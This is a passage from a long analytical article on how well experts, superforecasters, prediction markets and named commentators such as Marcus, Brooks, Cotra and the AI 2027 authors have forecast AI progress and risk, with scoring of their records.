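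The expert median also comes from an unusual set of experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested that, but the 3% median does not represent the opinion of AI researchers as a whole.

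Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a related survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who already had views, and superforecasters, who handle probabilities all the time. That seems likely, but as another commenter replied, even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

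### How accurate the participants were

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical scores. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of the participants.

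Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

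In both fields, the specialists expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in green energy. The experts' better scores on AI might reflect a real understanding of the subject, or only that enthusiasts do well in a field that happens to boom. Four results about the same few years of progress aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

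Individuals in both groups were less accurate than the simple baselines, but the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) similarly found that social scientists, on average, predicted social trends no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Social scientists who knew the particular subject and worked from past data did better.

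Forecasting no change would have been the worst available forecast on the four AI results, although a sceptic might conclude that it is the safest.

The tournament's designers had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters take a particular view of long-run risk. So far, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 are all close to zero. The forecasters with the best records did not consistently give lower figures than those with the worst, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that superforecasters' low figure for AI extinction deserves more trust because of their better records.

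It was a weak test, though, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck hides correlations:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation detectable in a sample of 169 people. So a modest link between accuracy and beliefs about risk could exist without having shown up yet.

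The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say so, and the experts gave 9%.

### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

The tournament asked people to forecast several years ahead, and few of them expected language models to improve as they did. A later survey asked about a single year, and it took place when everyone already knew that progress was fast. The website AI Digest ran this survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, asking its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered.

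According to Epoch AI, most of these forecasters were concerned about AI. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. Most had some experience in the field, but usually five years or less.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
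|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath one was easier than it looks in the table. At about the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who knew about o3 had much less improvement left to predict. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the best score was 66.3%, but the forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected score.

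The largest error, 20 points, was on cybersecurity tasks. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would suggest that their model could carry out attacks. After the break-ins of 2026, the cybersecurity error looks like the most important one in the table. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that they had not seen how quickly AI could improve at hacking, so people with opposite views of the danger made the same mistake.

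Forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months old, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion.

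By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm far more people.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, mainly because of the weapons question. Respondents had argued that models would not devise truly new threats, but a model could also meet the criteria by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so they reflect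 its judgement of its models rather than measured harm.

The survey's forecasts of capabilities, revenue and weapons ratings were mostly too low, which doesn't fit well with sceptics' frequent suspicion that worried people exaggerate everything about AI. But because so few sceptics took part, the survey can't show which side forecasts better. The nearest available comparison is between respondents who expected the most advanced AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, and the second was very slightly more accurate, though the difference could be chance.

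### How wording moves the answers

Before standing panels existed, the best evidence about expert opinion came from large surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, led several of them. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys are now useful mainly as history, because they show how much the answers depend on the question.

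The researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2023 put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. The even-chance date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The dates also changed between surveys. About twelve months earlier, in 2022, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164, which were 13 and 48 years later than the 2023 dates.

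The answers about danger were no more consistent. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others gave the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%, even though the first question already covers that case and so its probability can't be lower. Both figures therefore reflect the wording of the questions as well as what AI researchers believe.

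*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) goes too far in concluding that most debates about when AGI will arrive are about definitions and not technology. Definitions explain why two surveys disagree, but people also disagree widely when they answer exactly the same question.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP, a three-year panel that answers new questions about AI every month. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts, whom the institute divides into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Participants explain their reasoning, and their explanations from the first three rounds total 1.7 million words.

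A standing panel has two advantages over a one-off survey. The organisers can repeat a question to the same people to see who changes their mind and, over time, score the short-run forecasts to see who was accurate.

The panel's first three rounds provided little evidence for the common assumption that economists doubt AI and technologists oversell it. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the professions showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters gave similar answers to experts on most questions, but where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

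In the spring of 2026 the panel returned to a question from its first round, about how much AI will matter by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10, the maximum. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups more than halved in nine months.

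These answers are relevant to the view that AI is a normal technology, because its proponents compare AI to electricity. The experts thought level 8 was the most likely outcome, with a 35% chance, but they also gave the two higher levels a combined 35% chance.

The panel set a high bar for AGI: an AI system on general sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is several years later, so a newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

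One of the short-run forecasts was nearly out of date before the round closed. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the round opened on 20 April, the best model managed 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

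LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI develops new cancer cures and outdoes every software engineer. But the question had asked how the panellists of 2030 would describe the progress they had seen. If every expert were certain that 23% of those panellists would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23% even if no expert thought the scenario likely. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

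The panel has also considered harms smaller than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction in 2022 and may still be, but it would be wrong to cite them as expecting AI to be safe.

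### Missing the Riemann proof

In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. The median expert said 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter 81% or more. Bazir reports in AIGazine that the panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, although LEAP's launch summary mentions only 2040.

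Claude's part in the proof was large enough to count as substantial assistance by any ordinary reading. The forecast of 60% by 2040 therefore gets a good Brier score of 0.16, and 20% by 2030, if that was the figure, gets a poor 0.64. Both scores miss how early the proof came. It arrived about 1.3 years after the panel answered, out of the roughly 15.4 years that remained until the end of 2040. If the experts had thought a solution equally likely at any time, their 60% would imply

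$$1-(1-0.6)^{1.3/15.4}\approx 7\%$$

for a solution by November 2026. They probably expected AI to improve along the way, in which case the true figure was lower still.

The forecasting site Metaculus did no better. Mowshowitz reports that its forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by anyone, was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that this is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because many don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably a bit earlier than 2035, though it was still nowhere near 2026.

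A median of 2035 still allows for an earlier date. If one person's median was nine years away, another's was one year away, and each thought the weekly chance of a proof was constant until one arrived, the first gave the following week a chance of about 0.15% and the second about 1.3%. Both chances are small, but a proof in that week favours the second person by nine to one. That is strong evidence for a single event to provide against the slower forecast, but people are discussing this question because the answer was a surprise. A fair count would include all the questions where the expected date passed and nothing happened.

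Other forecasts on the subject depend heavily on the question's terms. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a qualifying solution before 2030, but only 17 people had answered. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because a mathematician guided it.

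Forecasters can overreact to a shock. A week after the announcement, bettors on one market raised the chance that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. (The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

AI systems are now competitive forecasters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, and in August an AI system led a Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament leaderboard is public. Narayanan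 and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting events such as elections has held so far, but AI is now much closer to proving it wrong.

Claude's general forecasting skill didn't help it with the Riemann hypothesis. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

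### A million resolved forecasts

One famous miss is weak evidence of how well crowds forecast in general. In October 2026 Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, and four colleagues published a much broader check in the journal PNAS. They collected about a million resolved forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). On prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

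According to the study's abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time, over periods from hours to years. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report on the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they improved mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

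An earlier draft, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more modest and notes that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) finds the enthusiasm for prediction markets annoying because a well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily informative. He compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently did better, except against bookmakers' odds, and in geopolitics they outperformed a Swedish university's model of combat deaths. This is better evidence than calibration alone that market prices contain information.

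Good calibration overall can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Le (2026) studied 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices stay too close to 50%. A political contract at 70 cents pays out more than 70% of the time, and one at 30 cents less than 30%. Someone who knows about these errors can correct for them if the next question resembles the old ones.

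The finding about technology suggests that people expect too much to happen too soon, but it is weak support for the sceptics because it averages over a very mixed category. A question about a phone's release date counts as much as one about a mathematical proof. Such an average can be misleading, as it would have been for participants in the 2022 tournament, who expected too much of green technology and too little of AI. Anyone who had lowered their AI forecasts to correct for a general bias about technology would have done better on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but worse on the Olympiad, the cybersecurity contests and the Riemann hypothesis.

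## Audits of named forecasters and published scenarios

The people who shape the argument about AI danger seldom enter forecasting tournaments. They write essays, scenarios and annual lists of predictions, which they or their critics later grade. Whoever picks the questions or grades the answers often hopes for a particular outcome, so most of these audits fall short of a fair record. They are still worth examining because many of the predictions were for dates that have now passed.

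### Two scenarios with dates

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a leading company might automate its own programming in early 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills almost everyone. The scenario contains many checkable predictions, and the authors graded those for 2025 themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

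Their main measure is a pace multiplier:

$$\text{pace multiplier}=\frac{\text{progress that happened}}{\text{progress the scenario predicted by then}}$$

A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing faults in real software, the best score was 72% when the authors wrote. They predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Counting in percentage points, the multiplier is

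$$\frac{74.5-72}{85-72}\approx 0.19$$

so progress on this test was about a fifth as fast as they had predicted.

Most of the other results were better, and the authors put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they care more about what the computing power achieves. This reason is sensible, and they deserve credit for preferring a method that lowers their own score.

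The result for the length of programming task that AI can complete also depends on the method. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the authors' original graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace on a corrected version. A strict grader would use 66%, since the original graph was what readers saw. The authors did well on revenue. They predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion.

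Dividing the scenario's timetable by the multiplier gives a new timetable. April 2025 to the start of 2027 is about 21 months, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, so the rapid automation that the scenario places in 2027 would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the end by roughly another year and the start by somewhat less. This method assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed. Events in 2025 could not test the scenario's most important claim, that progress will accelerate enormously once AI does the research.

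The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track. They had foreseen that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, and that programmers would adopt them before the public did. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles was already true at publication. They were wrong to expect the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at two months or less.

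By April 2026 a tracker of the scenario had sorted 53 of its predictions into 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 only beginning to show and 9 not yet testable. That makes 27 of 53 (51%) confirmed, ahead or on track, or 27 of 31 (87%) if you leave out the last two groups, which have no real verdict. The authors' 65% measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true, so it can't be compared with either figure. The person who runs the tracker has no connection with the authors, but chose the items alone, uses AI agents to collect the evidence, and hopes the project will create a sense of urgency.

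Over 2025 the authors came to expect slower progress, but in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In their update for the second quarter of 2026, the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the poor result on SWE-bench no longer lowers the average. They also acknowledged new misses. For example, the scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

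It would be unfair to treat the dates in *AI 2027* as its authors' best guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer that appears in the story in 2027. If no such programmer appears in 2027, the scenario will have been wrong, but that won't make Lifland's forecast wrong. Still, the authors chose to put the date in the title, and most readers will remember it.

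*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, made similar predictions a year earlier. A scorecard from mid-2026 breaks the essay down into eight predictions. Its compiler, who used Claude to gather much of the evidence, marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three marked as on track were that AI would outperform college graduates at knowledge work, that the combined effect of more computing power and better methods would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment would rise sharply.

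The prediction marked wrong is that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best freely available models were only three to six months behind the leaders. The compiler concedes that Aschenbrenner may have meant only that the very best models would remain proprietary, which is still true. You could report this record as three out of four or three out of eight. Either way, the essay's predictions about the intelligence explosion and the struggle over superintelligence, which bear most directly on danger, are still undecided.

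### Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who worries about catastrophe, took part in a much fairer test, the AI Digest survey about 2025. Other people wrote the questions and judged the answers, and Epoch AI reports that she came third of 421. She still made large errors. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and expected the three AI companies' annualised revenue to reach only $17 billion, a little over half the true figure.

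For 2026 she wrote her own questions. She named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage five of the ten:

$$5\times0.8+5\times0.2=5$$

She checked them on 13 August, about 60% of the way from the forecast to the deadline. An even pace would have produced three by then.

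Two of the milestones had clearly been reached. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a child would, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. Two more were arguable. AI could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt, and agents had proved new theorems, although several people doubted that those agents could write a publishable paper about them. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film.

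Planned Obsolescence concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted. The number of successes alone can't establish this, since two would be slower than an even pace and four would be faster. Her forecast for METR's measure of programming tasks is better evidence for the conclusion. In January she expected AI to have a 50% chance of completing a 24-hour task by December, and by early March that forecast looked too cautious.

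Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for much longer, but he has made few forecasts that anyone can score. When someone suggested in 2025 that humanity had five years left, he replied that this was a lot of time, then explained that he was partly joking. Taylor includes the remark in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of other people's forecasts, but it would be hard to grade.

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight, and listed some of Yudkowsky's past errors. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky thought advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI more capable than people, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Later that decade he still thought a small group might make a sudden leap to superintelligence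 without huge amounts of computing power. So far, AI has improved in many steps and has come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computing power.

Garfinkel picked these examples because they were errors, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky had also disowned the earliest of them long before Garfinkel wrote. They still belong in a complete record, especially the nanotechnology forecast, which was a confident and mistaken prediction of extinction.

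Yudkowsky's best-known success is a forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 he put the chance of AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at over 16%, while Paul Christiano put it at under 8%. AI won gold in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. At exactly 16% and 8%, their Brier scores would be 0.71 and 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The two men were arguing about whether AI would advance in sudden jumps or fairly smoothly, and one result that surprised them both is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

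### Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus has made so many predictions that how his record looks depends heavily on who assesses it. In March 2024 he posted seven about that year. They included seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, modest corporate adoption, no reliable fix for false answers, and "no massive advance", by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus calls all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3.

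A critic who graded the same seven predictions at Marcus's request gave him 3.25. The two agreed about the predictions on false answers and price wars, and disagreed most about the prediction of no massive advance. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did introduce reasoning models, which the critic considers the biggest advance in years. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was the explicit test he had set, and that nearly everyone else had expected it. He deserves credit for that prediction, since in January 2024 one prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. But a reader who relied on "no massive advance" would have been badly prepared for reasoning models.

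Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones (94%) as correct. About half of the 17 were predictions that something would continue: lawsuits, weak regulation, unreliable answers, modest profits. Always predicting no change would have scored nearly as well. The State of AI Report says of its own predictions that a forecaster who always expects nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

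That is a little harsh on Marcus, because a forecast of "no change" is useful when famous people are predicting a revolution within the year. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which Taylor marks as mostly false.

The 94% also leaves out eight predictions that Marcus made with medium or low confidence. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of leading AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. Marcus had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round.

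In a much larger audit, davegoldblatt (2026) had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and judge them on the evidence available in March 2026. The claims were more often right than wrong, a better record than his critics suggest, and the specific, technical ones did best. Using every post removes most of the risk of cherry-picking. But many of the claims describe what AI could not do at the time rather than predict what it would not do next. Marcus also repeats himself, so one correct opinion can count many times.

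Gary Marcus's claims about current AI can go out of date quickly. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critic gave o1, an OpenAI model available for $20 a month, questions that an older OpenAI model had failed. The older model had left several states out of a table of all 50. The newer model listed them all and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had reported. A real failure in one model can therefore be weak evidence about the best AI available.

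Marcus has also offered to bet on his views. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, challenged Musk over his predictions about AI, but an offer that nobody accepts has no result to score. The bet with Miles Brundage does have an opponent and a deadline. Under the terms that Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He would then receive a $2,000 donation to a charity of his choice, but if he loses he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Those odds make sense only for someone who is at least 91% sure of winning:

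$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 0.91$$

As with MacAskill's bet on economic growth, the terms reveal much less about what the other side believes.

Four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what people can do, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least two of those four, even if it does the other six. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Taylor thinks that at the end of that year AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, answering questions about a novel. The bet is about general intelligence, not danger, and Marcus and Brundage both want safeguards on rapid progress.

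### Brooks's scorecard and Zitron's predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps one of the most transparent records on the sceptical side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He has never changed their wording or dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic about how fast these technologies would progress.

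Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it is right even if the event never happens. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%, so he is right, but anyone who had planned for 30% in 2027 would have been far off. Adding a latest date makes the test much stricter, but only two of the 14 entries in his table on robotics and AI have both dates.

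One of those two succeeded. Brooks predicted that researchers would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and language models took off in 2023. He admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the year.

Brooks's prediction about self-driving taxis is harder to grade. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Waymo's passengers seem to have had one for years. Brooks puts Waymo's cars in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but depend on people behind the scenes. He has good evidence that the cars need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm that they could pass dead traffic lights. But he invented the category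 seven years after making the predictions, and a neutral grader might well mark this one wrong.

He is sometimes strict with himself too. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agrees to count Waymo's service when judging his prediction that such taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028, which makes the prediction easier to refute. In the same post, he judges seven predictions before their dates have passed, leaving 19 open. He counts six as correct and admits that one was too optimistic, because tourist flights to the edge of space will not be running more than once a week by the end of 2026. His reasons are convincing, but it would be fairer to wait until the dates have passed. None of the predictions in his tables concerns an AI catastrophe.

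Ed Zitron, a popular critic of the AI industry, has done much worse. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts behind them, and removed any that were untestable or almost certain to come true. He concludes that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything". Luu says he has no stake in AI companies beyond index funds and some small investments.

In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. He also said someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users, but it reached 750 million. Luu's larger complaint is that Zitron reasons badly, citing numbers that don't support his conclusions.

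Luu also found that one of Zitron's critics had been unfair to him. The critic's list on Reddit included a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out of his own audit because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

Zitron's predictions are about business and what AI can do. His errors are a good reason to distrust his claims that progress has stopped, but they are not evidence that AI will kill anyone. A financial crash would not prove that AI is safe either, because the models would still exist after the companies that made them went bankrupt.

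### Who chose the questions

The results are easier to compare alongside the people who produced them.

| Record | Who chose the items | Who graded them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2025 | Survey organisers | Survey organisers | Third of 421 |
| Cotra, 2026, up to August | Cotra | Cotra, with two AI models | Two to four of ten, when an even pace would give three |
| *AI 2027*, predictions for 2025 | The authors | The authors | About 65% of the predicted pace |
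| *AI 2027*, up to April 2026 | An outsider | The same outsider, with AI agents | 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track |
| *Situational Awareness* | An outsider, with Claude | The same outsider | Three on track, one wrong, four undecided |
| Marcus, 2024 | Marcus | Marcus, then a critic | Seven of seven, then 3.25 of seven |
| Marcus, 2025, high confidence only | Marcus | Marcus | 16 of 17 |
| Brooks, from 2018 | Brooks | Brooks | Mostly right, 19 still open |
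| Zitron | ChatGPT, then Luu | Luu | Nearly all wrong |

Cotra's result for 2025 is the only one in which other people wrote the questions before anyone knew the outcomes and then judged the answers. In every other case, the forecaster or a later auditor chose which predictions to count, and that choice could have changed the total a lot. Marcus's score for 2024 is less than half as high when a critic grades his predictions. That gap is smaller than the one between Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%, but it is still large enough to reverse the verdict.

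Forecasters who grade their own predictions can get a flattering result without being dishonest. They know what they meant, so they accept outcomes that a stranger would reject. They may also change which predictions they count. Marcus reports his high-confidence ones, Brooks added a category, and *AI 2027* retired some of its oldest predictions. Each choice has a reasonable explanation, and each improved the overall score. Critics make the opposite mistake by looking for the most embarrassing failures.

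Even an impartial auditor can end up with a skewed sample. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 from 12 people, and only Marcus's was fully correct. Nine of the others were wrong because they overestimated AI. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive, so the sample was likely to make sceptics look good. One of the nine gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Claude helped to solve one 11 months after the deadline, and many people with better scores for 2025 would have been much more surprised by that than the forecaster who gave the 60% chance.

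Comparing the percentages in the table does not show which camp forecasts better, because Marcus's 94% measures how often the world stayed roughly as it was, while the 65% for *AI 2027* measures how fast it changed. The end of 2027 should allow a more direct comparison, because Marcus has predicted no artificial general intelligence by then and Brundage has predicted something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects".

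### Right about what?

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, thinks that people concerned about AI risk have already earned more trust than the sceptics. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalls attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and being dismayed that everyone was talking about AI risk. He wrote an article suggesting that the topic was a distraction from helping the poor. Several of the people he met went on to build careers on the belief that AI would become hugely important, and he now says that they were right and he was wrong.

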